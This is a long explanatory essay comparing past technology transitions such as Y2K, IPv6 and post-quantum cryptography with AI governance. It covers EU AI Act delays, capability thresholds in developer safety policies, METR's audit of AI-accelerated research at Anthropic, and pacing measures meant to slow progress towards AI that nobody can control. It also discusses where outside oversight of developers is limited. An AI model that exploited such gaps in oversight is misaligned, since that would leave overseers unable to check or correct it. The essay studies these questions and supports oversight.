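NIST uses the term cryptographic agility for the ability to replace encryption methods without weakening security or interrupting operations. Programmers have often written a specific method directly into a program, so changing it means altering, testing and reinstalling the software. In an agile system, an administrator can choose another method in a settings file, and the program gets it from a shared library that accepts new methods. The equipment that stores keys must also handle different key sizes, since the new keys differ in size from the old ones.

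Chrome has already made one such change. Its first post-quantum connections used a draft of ML-KEM that was incompatible with the final standard. In November 2024, three months after NIST published the standard, Google switched Chrome to the final version in a routine update.

Agility also creates a risk. If two computers can negotiate which encryption method to use, an attacker may be able to trick them into choosing the weakest one they share. Administrators therefore need to be able to switch off old methods completely. In M-26-15, Vought told agencies to make all their systems agile between 2028 and 2030, including those that can keep their old encryption until 2035.

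This is useful even if the forecasts of Q-Day are wrong, because it shortens the lead time for any later change. An organisation that needs seven years to replace its encryption has to act on distant and uncertain forecasts. If it needed only six months, it could wait for much better evidence about which methods to trust, though any encrypted secrets spies had already collected would still be exposed.

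### Too early, too late or unfunded

The argument for waiting is that the new methods are young. Cryptographers have had decades to attack RSA, and SIKE looked sound until the year somebody broke it. The lattice attack of November 2026 adds to the worry. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack is far from practical for now, and that results in three other papers Anthropic released with it support the security of lattice methods. But CIRG, the group of outside cryptographers that assessed the work, thinks it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack soon, and wants NIST to standardise more methods based on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient.

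This objection is weak against hybrid key establishment, because the old method stays in place if the new one fails. It is stronger for long-lived hardware that can check only one kind of signature, because a wrong choice could mean buying the equipment twice. Civilian agencies can use SLH-DSA, a signature method that doesn't rely on lattices. The NSA's rules exclude it but allow other lattice-free methods for signing the software built into devices.

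The argument that 2030 is too late begins with messages that must stay secret for many years. If a message must stay secret for ten years and an agency sends it with the old encryption on the last permitted day, it will be exposed if Q-Day comes before the end of 2040. For a system in the 2035 group, the risk would last until the end of 2045. The memorandum reduces this problem by giving priority to systems whose data will still be sensitive in 2030, but agencies have to identify those systems correctly.

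The weaknesses that AI companies disclosed in December 2026 strengthen this case. NIST responded by urging organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the move to quantum-safe encryption, starting with high-risk systems, only five weeks after it said that the existing deadlines left little margin. According to BagheeraAltered, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they intended, and Cloudflare has brought its target forward from 2029 to 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic know the unpublished details, so their decision is some evidence that 2030 is too late. It is weaker evidence that a government department could move as fast, because they are young companies with mostly modern software and few decades-old devices.

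Money may be the most serious problem. The executive order applies "subject to the availability of appropriations", a standard phrase meaning that Congress still has to provide the funds. In July 2024 the White House estimated that the change would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, excluding national security systems. Agencies had not finished their inventories then, and GAO found that many still had no proper way to estimate what they would need. The first estimates for federal Y2K repairs also rested on incomplete information, and they nearly quadrupled in just over two years.

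The order tells officials to look for savings through shared purchasing, training and technical support, and Vought told agencies to combine the work with upgrades they had already planned. That should reduce the cost for equipment due for replacement before 2030. But if an agency had meant to keep a system until 2040, somebody still has to find new money or accept the risk. Congress gave agencies emergency money for Y2K only 15 months before the deadline, and they could still use it because faults were quick to repair once found. Money that arrived in late 2029 would be too late for any product that still had to spend 18 months in NIST's validation queue.

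## Dates and capability thresholds in AI law and company policy

NIST had published new encryption methods before the White House set binding dates for installing them. The European Union, by contrast, set dates in its AI Act for duties that relied on technical standards nobody had written yet, and in July 2026 it postponed the most demanding of those duties. The companies that develop the most capable AI mostly use capability thresholds instead of dates.

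### The AI Act's original dates

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to start in stages over the next three years. Bans on a few uses came first, in February 2025. Duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, followed that August. The largest group of duties concerns "high-risk" systems, whose makers have to manage the risks, keep technical records and make sure a person can oversee the system. Some of these systems stand alone, such as software that ranks job applicants, while others are part of products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices.

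The law states these duties in general terms, so companies need technical standards to know how to test accuracy or which records to keep. Regulators presume that a company following an official European standard complies with the law. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish the AI standards by April 2025. Companies would then have had 15 months to apply them before the main high-risk duties began on 2 August 2026. The standards bodies missed the deadline, which left companies less time to prepare.

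### How the EU postponed the high-risk duties

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Duties for stand-alone systems would begin six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and duties for products twelve months after. The proposal also set a latest start date for each. Without those dates, it would have resembled the American television law of 1997, whose deadline depended on how many households were ready. The European Parliament and EU governments dropped the condition and chose fixed dates, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies.

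The table combines the Act's original dates with the new ones in SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* and *EU AI Omnibus*.

| Duty | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated images, sound and video | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems that stand alone | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

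The amendments also added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Legislators were evidently willing to set an early date where companies did not need a new standard to know how to comply.

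The Council, which represents EU governments, gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, as Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. That was six days before the high-risk duties would have started, the same margin as in the American television delay. Until then the original date was binding, and in May *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus (Proposal November 2025)* (2026) still advised companies to prepare for August. For eight months, a company could save money by assuming the postponement would pass, but it would have had almost no time to comply if the negotiations had failed. Companies that prepared for the original date did work that their competitors could put off for 16 months.

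The EU gave two main reasons for the delay. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says that companies were supposed to have the standards and guidelines before the duties began. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) says that the EU also wanted to reduce the regulatory burden. Only the second reason would justify a delay once the standards are ready.

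More than a hundred civil society groups had opposed the wider package in November 2025 as a rollback of digital rights. The delay for high-risk AI means that people whom software rejects for a job or loan must wait longer for the law's protection. Some may never be protected from the system that rejected them, because the Act mostly exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. A later start date therefore exempts more systems.

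Some delay was probably justified, since without standards small companies would have had to guess what the law required or pay consultants to do so. The EU also said what should be finished in the extra time. But the new dates apply whether or not the standards exist, and the standards bodies face no penalty for being late again. If they are late, companies will have a strong argument for another postponement in 2027.

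### Calls for an international framework

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He has no power to impose that deadline. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from the Commission's proposal to entry into force, even though the 27 member countries already shared a parliament and a court. A global framework could be much shorter than the AI Act, but it would have to include governments that trust one another far less.

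The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, sets no deadlines. The signatories, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the agreement also has no common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Without a date or a limit, nobody can say that a signatory is late in keeping its promise.

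### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold requires a developer to have certain precautions in place once a model reaches a stated level of capability. The developer tests its models as it builds them, so it does not have to predict when AI will become dangerous. For example, if a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, its developer might have to filter the model's answers and protect it better against theft. The developer has to take these precautions sooner if progress speeds up, and never has to pay for them if progress stalls before the threshold.

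The AI Act also has a simpler trigger. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" and places extra duties on its developer. Anyone with the training records can check this number. But it measures computing, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing.

Measuring ability directly is harder, and the threshold also has to be low enough to leave time for the precautions. Suppose a model would take *B* months at the usual pace to get from the threshold to the level where it could do serious harm. If progress speeds up by a factor *s*, the developer has only *B*/*s* months. A margin of 12 months shrinks to six when the pace of progress doubles, and the developer also loses whatever time it takes to notice that a model has crossed the threshold.

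### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic has a threshold for the speed of progress itself. The worry is that AI will accelerate the research that produces the next AI, so that each new model arrives sooner and leaves less time to test it. The rule is part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published plan for managing severe risks. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version of July 2026. Anthropic has met the threshold when two things are true:

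- it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research;
- AI is a plausible cause, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs.

The words "or expects" allow a company to act before it has observed doubled progress. Observing it would take months of data, and models would keep improving while the company collected them. But the wording also leaves more to the company's judgement.

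Progress at twice the old rate would also come later in the process than it sounds. Cotra, who works for the evaluation group METR, roughly estimates that researchers would have to work about ten times as fast to produce it. Some progress comes from using more computing for training, so to double the overall rate, algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing for their experiments. If labour and computing matter equally and only labour increases, doubling the output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. The estimate also allows for new ideas becoming harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The assumption about labour and computing is a simplification, and Cotra says the true figure could be much higher or lower.

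### METR's estimate of the speed-up

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, studied Anthropic from August to October 2026. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal test scores, computing records and data on employees' AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear criteria for success.

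The main published evidence is a score that combines the results of many tests. It is Anthropic's version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the score | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same score with other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
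| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic may have had a slow period before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger. This matters because the policy's threshold compares progress with the fastest sustained rate, and METR's comparison period may have been slower than that.

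Anthropic also shared test scores for unreleased models with METR, which strengthened the case for a lasting change in the rate of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that results from public models alone could still be explained by a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at the old rate. The scores of later internal models do not fit that explanation.

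METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of it. If the rate of progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 times the old rate. Whether that meets the threshold depends on how one reads the policy. In Cotra's summary, the overall rate has to double and AI only has to be a plausible cause, so Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

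Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted it because it could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but said that the details were commercially sensitive. The published figures alone make it very likely that Anthropic's progress sped up, but much less certain that it doubled.

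### What Anthropic reported, and when

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. METR also thought the report left out how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

Anthropic published its next risk report in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) says that the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence, because its best tests had become too easy to measure further improvement. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, according to Brinsa, and the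 company added that the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the November assessment, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In Anthropic's defence, the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, and it gave METR the private figures that made the criticism possible. Even so, a threshold is supposed to trigger action, and "not yet" reassured readers more than the private estimate justified.

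In early November, Anthropic said in the securities filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace and what it expected future models to do, not on the observed effects of current models, so it could say it had met the threshold without agreeing that progress had already doubled.

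If the July models had crossed the threshold, Anthropic took almost four months to say so. If progress doubled in speed, a 12-month margin would leave six months for precautions, and the delay would use up almost four of them. This is only an illustration, because nobody has published the real margin.

### OpenAI's thresholds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for AI that improves AI. A model reaches "High" when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI must then meet a stated security standard. At "Critical", AI research is fully automated. Signs of this would be an AI system that outperforms human research scientists, or generational improvements in models that take a fifth of the time they took in 2024, sustained for several months.

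If OpenAI used only the second sign, it would learn of the danger very late, because a company working at five times its old speed makes 15 months of progress in three months. Anthropic's threshold should give an earlier warning because it uses a factor of two and takes expectations into account. But OpenAI's framework has a plainer consequence, which is that the company is supposed to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards for the Critical level.

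The two frameworks use different baselines and measures, so the same model could cross a threshold at one company but not at the other. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase overall risk, but the clause shows how competition can weaken a threshold that only one company has to obey.

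### Anthropic's pacing measures

Three weeks after Anthropic's second filing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Amodei said the next generation needed "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Alignment means getting a model to act as people intend, and much of the security work is protecting the trained model from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

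This is the best public evidence on whether the precautions were ready, and by Amodei's own standard they were not. Anthropic deserves credit for waiting, but it had to stop and catch up, and an early threshold is meant to get the precautions finished before anyone needs them.

A company can meet the terms of its policy on paper while a safeguard it has installed is not working. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automatic filters meant to catch dangerous requests. Anthropic also raised its estimate of one chemical and biological risk for that period.

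The other measure is a waiting period. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that AI companies need to slow down but should not stop, partly because stopping might let authoritarian states build the technology first. It proposes a legally required waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every developer, which a government agency could extend.

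The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much time these measures would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The waiting periods do more if developers keep to them throughout the period of rapid progress:

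| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The pretraining delay probably gains so little because other research continues. Researchers can spend the six weeks finding better methods, and the model they start training in January will benefit from them. A waiting period keeps researchers from using the newest model, so it slows the research that AI is accelerating. These figures come from a quantitative model with very wide uncertainty, but the comparison between the measures is probably more reliable than the number of days.

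Amodei argues that six weeks is substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a fair measure of how much ground Anthropic loses to its competitors, but the AI Futures estimate measures how much time the public gains, and the two can differ a lot. Investors did not seem worried about the lost ground. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), though other news may have contributed.

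Critics want much more. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that AI nobody can control is six model generations away, so waiting 14 days at each generation would gain 84 days. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop even if its competitors do not. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter, so such a slowdown would need an international agreement. Amodei seems to expect that safety research can succeed sooner. He and his critics disagree mainly about the lead time, meaning how long the precautions take, and nobody has a reliable estimate of it.

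Lifland still welcomes the 14-day wait as practice. The wait is also easier to apply than a capability threshold, because it begins when training ends and the company only has to decide whether the model advances the frontier.

### Who measures and who enforces

Anthropic decides for itself whether it has met its threshold, and METR could check only because Anthropic gave it access. METR took no payment and kept control of its conclusions, but partway through the assessment Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between safety and capabilities. METR noted that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. One member of its team received a job offer from Anthropic during discussions with the company but declined it, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed the work. METR disclosed all of this, but an auditor that needs the company's permission is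 in a weaker position than the auditors who checked federal agencies' Y2K reports.

An outside group can assess risk at several competing companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents used inside the companies. The companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions the report identifies. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, could also have requested an external review of the August report but had not.

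Enforcement is weaker than measurement. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the EU can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaking the high-risk rules, once they apply, and the 2026 amendments gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. But those rules cover particular uses of AI, such as hiring, and not the pace of a company's research.

California comes closer with a law that took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers still write their own frameworks and can change them if they publish the new version and their reasons. The penalty is also small for a company such as Anthropic, which raised $81 billion when it listed its shares that November. Securities law may have been a stronger incentive to be accurate about the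 threshold, because a company that misleads its investors can face much larger claims.

In June, Amodei called for mandatory testing for several dangers, including automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November essay proposes that government should be able to block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Government would block a model that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

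Lifland agrees that government should have this power but doubts that thresholds are the best way to slow development now. Officials would have to make disputed judgements about each model, which the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle. The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the computing that companies use for AI research. Inspectors can measure computing more easily than danger, and a cap would take effect without anyone first proving that a model was dangerous. But computing is only an indirect measure of risk, as with the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, so regulators would have to keep lowering the cap as methods improved. They would also need access to the companies' computing records, which METR's cancelled check would have examined.

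## What drove early action and what drove delay

People are still arguing about who should measure the risks of AI and who should enforce limits on it. People faced similar questions during the earlier technical changes and answered them in different ways.

| | Y2K | IPv4 exhaustion | Television switchover | Post-quantum cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who fixed the date, and who could move it? | The calendar; nobody could | Demand for addresses; nobody set it | Governments, which could move it | Nobody sets Q-Day; governments set the deadlines for the response |
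| Did people know the repair at the start? | Yes | From 1995 | Yes | No; the first standards came in 2024 |
| Who paid, and who would have suffered? | Mostly the same organisations | Networks would have paid; newcomers, users and developers bore much of the harm | Broadcasters, households and governments paid; households with old sets would have lost television | Owners of systems pay; their customers may suffer too |
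| Was there a workaround? | Windowing, which still meant correcting each program | Address sharing, with no end date | Broadcasting both signals, which tied up the airwaves | Not for most long-lived devices |
| Who checked progress? | Auditors, budget officials and Congress | Researchers, who had no power over networks | Regulators, auditors and a ratings company | Auditors in the US government; few outsiders elsewhere |
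| What happened? | Few serious failures | The internet kept growing on IPv4 | Britain finished on time; the United States postponed by four months | Web traffic changed quickly; certificates and devices lag |

Seven explanations for early action seem plausible: a known date, harm that falls on those who must act, a known fix, the lack of a workaround, outside enforcement, public measurement, and help for people who cannot pay. Each fits at least one case but also has a counterexample.

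### A known date

Y2K's fixed deadline explains when the work finished much better than when it began. People who worked on Y2K often credit the deadline with getting the work done. Nobody could lobby to postpone 1 January 2000, and organisations that had started late worked faster as it approached. But programmers had always known when the century would end, and Robert Bemer published an explicit warning in 1979. Congress didn't hold its first hearing until 1996.

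A comparison within the US government suggests that the deadline played a larger role. GAO keeps a list of federal activities especially vulnerable to waste or mismanagement, and it added Y2K in February 1997 to draw attention to the problem. Information security was also on the list. By September 2000, agencies had finished their Y2K work, but GAO still counted computer security among the government's major challenges. The same agencies and auditors dealt with both problems, but only Y2K had a deadline. The deadline may not explain the whole difference, though, because Y2K was also a job that agencies could finish.

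An accurate forecast did very little to speed the move from IPv4 to IPv6. In 2007 Geoff Huston predicted, to within a year, when the regional supply of IPv4 addresses would run out, but in 2012 only about 0.5 percent of users had IPv6. Early action doesn't always require a known date. Post-quantum key agreement spread to more than half of Cloudflare's human traffic in under two years, though nobody knows when Q-Day will come.

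### Harm to the people who must act

Self-interest explains much of the Y2K work, because a bank with a faulty system could lose its own records and customers. A network that stayed on IPv4 lost little, and part of the burden fell on other people.

People don't always act in time, even when they know the harm is certain and will fall on them. Despite years of publicity, some American households weren't ready for the switch to digital television and lost their picture. The small merchants who skipped a card-payment upgrade before 2000 also had something to lose, though their customers bore much of the trouble.

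### A known repair and no workaround

Knowing the repair makes it possible to act late and still succeed, as many organisations did with Y2K, but it does not make people act early, as the slow move to IPv6 shows. Network engineers had the IPv6 specification more than 15 years before the central pool of IPv4 addresses ran out. A known repair may even encourage delay, because managers can put off a routine job with less risk than one that still needs research. Cryptographers had no agreed replacement for RSA in 2016, so organisations that waited for the standards had a better excuse than those that put off a known repair.

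A workaround causes the most delay when it lets people skip the preparation altogether and has no end date. Address sharing let a network put off IPv6 indefinitely. Windowing made the Y2K repairs cheaper, but programmers still had to finish them before 2000. Preparation can also be slow without a workaround. A factory controller that can check only old signatures may have no workaround for Q-Day, and such devices are among the hardest to change.

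### Enforcement, measurement and help

Enforcement worked better when rules required somebody to complete the change itself. British broadcasters had to follow the switchover timetable to keep their licences, and they finished on time. The US government had authority over its own agencies, but its first IPv6 order did not require them to use the protocol. The American television law of 1997 had a similar weakness, because it let analogue broadcasts continue if households were not ready.

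Public measurement seems to have helped with Y2K. Congress graded each agency, and GAO issued more than 160 reports and statements to Congress on the problem. But APNIC researchers have published figures on IPv6 for more than a decade, and American adoption was flat for about five of those years. A low national percentage for IPv6 doesn't embarrass anyone in particular, whereas a bad Y2K grade embarrassed the head of a particular agency, who had to answer to Congress.

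GAO put most weight on leadership, calling it a pivotal reason for the success. Its evidence came partly from a meeting of 22 people from government and business, and from lessons-learned documents written by nine of the 24 major agencies, whose validity GAO did not assess. People who have just run a successful programme are likely to think well of its management, so this is fairly weak evidence that leadership mattered more than the date or the money.

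Help with costs mattered most to a minority. The US Treasury credited emergency money with getting some of its Y2K repairs done in time, and converter-box coupons probably helped some of the last American households prepare. But Britain finished its television switchover on time even though few eligible people used its help scheme. Help can also cause delay if the money runs out, as happened with the American coupons.

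### Why people put off a job they mean to do

People sometimes delay without any outside cause because of what economists call present bias, the habit of giving extra weight to immediate drawbacks and benefits. Someone with this habit may sincerely plan to do an unpleasant job next week, then make the same plan again when next week comes.

*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) shows that how long people delay depends heavily on whether they know they have present bias. In its example, you must write a report on one of four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films get better each week, so the value of the one you miss rises from 3 to 5, 8 and then 13. The report is worth the same whenever you finish it. A person without present bias writes it on the first Saturday and misses only the film worth 3.

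Now take someone who counts all future costs at half their real size but does not expect to do so again:

| Saturday | Cost of acting now | Half the cost of acting next week | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 2.5 | Wait |
| Second | 5 | 4 | Wait |
| Third | 8 | 6.5 | Wait |
| Fourth | 13 | – | Must act |

Each week, this person plans to write the report the following Saturday because waiting looks better, and ends up missing the best film without ever deciding to.

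Someone who has the same habit but is aware of it reasons backwards from the last Saturday. They know that on the third Saturday, 8 now will look worse than half of 13, so if the report is still unwritten, they will wait until the last. On the second Saturday, they are therefore choosing between 5 now and half of 13, which is 6.5, so they write it then. On the first Saturday, they can safely wait because they know they will write the report the next week. Knowing about the habit reduces the loss from 13 to 5, though not to 3.

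Even a slight bias toward the present can be expensive for someone who does not foresee it. Suppose a job gets 5 percent more expensive every week, and its owner counts future costs at 90 percent of their actual value. Next week's cost then seems to be only 94.5 percent of today's (0.9 × 1.05), so the owner waits. The same calculation applies every week, and after 20 weeks the job costs about 2.7 times as much.

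Foresight can also make people act too soon, so early action isn't always well timed. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, a student can write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. The paper is worth 12 if written on Friday and 18 on either of the other days, while the effort it takes counts as 3 on Friday, 8 on Saturday and 13 on Sunday. Saturday is best, with a gain of 10. But a student who gives everything in the future half weight, including the reward, and who waits until Saturday would then put the work off again and end up with Sunday's gain of 5. A student who foresees this writes the paper on Friday, for a gain of 9.

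The Saturday example fits the early history of Y2K quite well. Programmers expected to replace their old software before 2000, much as the person in the example expects to write the report next week. Meanwhile they wrote more programs with the same fault. Quiggin, who thinks most of the later spending was wasted, also says that it was too late to reach full compliance at low cost by the time politicians took notice in the late 1990s.

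Procrastination explains the delays of the 1990s less well, because Y2K repairs were getting cheaper, and waiting can be sensible when prices are falling. Waiting can also be sensible for a manager who expects to change jobs before the deadline, although the organisation then pays for the delay. If a record shows only when the work began, we cannot tell from it whether a manager was procrastinating, hoping for a lower price or leaving the problem to a successor.

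### Experiments on deadlines

Intermediate deadlines might help people who procrastinate. For two decades, the best-known evidence for this was *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2002). *Psychological Science* retracted the paper on 2 September 2026, according to Retraction Watch (*Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*, 2026).

In one of the paper's two main experiments, 99 professionals on a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had to write three short papers. One class had evenly spaced deadlines, and students in the other chose their own, with a penalty of 1 percent of the grade for each day late. The average grades were about 89 with imposed deadlines and 86 with chosen ones. In the other experiment, 60 students proofread three meaningless texts, each with 100 planted errors. They earned 10 cents per error found and lost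 $1 per day late. The paper reported an average of 136.1 corrections for people with weekly deadlines, 71.1 for people with a single deadline after three weeks, and a figure in between for those who set their own.

In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2026) concluded that somebody had tampered with the proofreading data or made them up. Of the 20 people with a single deadline, 18 had exactly the same number of corrections as another participant on each of the three texts. The effect was also implausibly large, bigger in statistical terms than the difference in height between men and women.

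*Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)* reports signs that somebody altered 13 grades in the class that chose its own deadlines. Twelve of the changes supported the claim that students who spread out their deadlines did better. The gap between the two classes remains after the changes are undone, but two classes can differ for many reasons.

In *Wertenbroch Response to Data Colada Posts 138 139*, Wertenbroch accepts that much or all of the data are false and says he never had access to them. Ariely has said that the data cannot be trusted and that he is not sure how this happened.

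The problems emerged after Hyndman and Bisin repeated the proofreading experiment. For *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"* (2025), they recruited 124 people and doubled both the pay and the penalty. Errors found, lateness and earnings did not differ significantly between the three kinds of deadline. They chose the sample size to detect effects as large as the original ones, so they could have missed a modest benefit. Only about 40 percent of participants submitted all three texts, which made the results less precise.

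Other experiments suggest that extra deadlines can do harm. Hyndman and Bisin describe one by Burger and colleagues, published in 2011, which paid people $95 if they studied for 75 hours over five weeks. More than 60 percent finished when they had only the final deadline, but only about 40 percent did when they also had weekly targets. In an earlier study by Hyndman and Bisin, *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, people could not submit a task after its deadline, and deadlines again lowered completion. Participants left the work until late and then misjudged how hard it was. A deadline also prevents people from doing a job later, when it might be easier.

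People seem to want deadlines, even if the benefit is doubtful. In Hyndman and Bisin's replication, about nine in ten participants who could set themselves a binding deadline did so, although missing it would cost them money.

The experiments do not show that the 1 January 2000 deadline was unhelpful, because they tested extra deadlines for individuals doing small jobs. The White House budget office set an earlier deadline for Y2K repairs, which also left agencies time to correct mistakes. That time matters if people tend to misjudge how hard the work will be.

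### Whether voters reward preparation

Politicians have another reason to wait if voters notice help after a disaster but not the work that prevents one. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this with spending and election results from 3,141 US counties for the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time, allowing for national swings. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on disaster relief, but spending on preparedness won it no votes on average.

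Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage, over $7 of it within a single election cycle. Since about half the benefit came that soon, impatience is probably not the whole explanation. They suggest several others. Relief often goes directly to individuals, while preparedness mostly benefits everyone in an area. Relief is also easier to see, and a president may have left office before a flood tests the new defences. Even if a flood does come, voters cannot see the damage the defences prevented.

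Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, object that votes don't show what voters want if voters don't know what the government has spent. In their national surveys, large majorities supported more spending on prevention, even when it meant higher taxes or less relief. Respondents also rewarded hypothetical candidates more for prevention than for relief. Survey respondents don't have to pay for the spending they support, but the paper also examines real ballot measures on disaster prevention, which passed as often as other measures.

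The two findings are compatible because voters may value preparation but fail to reward it when nobody tells them about it. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Legislators who believe this have little reason to publicise preparation, so voters still don't hear about it.

Congress's behaviour fits this only partly. It provided more money for television coupons after millions of households had joined a waiting list, when the problem was easy to see. But it funded Y2K repairs 15 months before the deadline, after years of hearings and heavy press coverage. If lack of information is the main obstacle, that publicity may have made the spending politically easier, though nobody has tested whether the spending won any votes.

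### When waiting is the best choice

Network operators that put off IPv6 were often not procrastinating, because the delay didn't go against their own long-term interest. Huston's 2024 article for APNIC describes an industry whose engineers were fully occupied with growth from 1995 to 2005 and then had to connect large numbers of smartphones. Even a manager who weighed the future as heavily as the present could have put IPv6 last.

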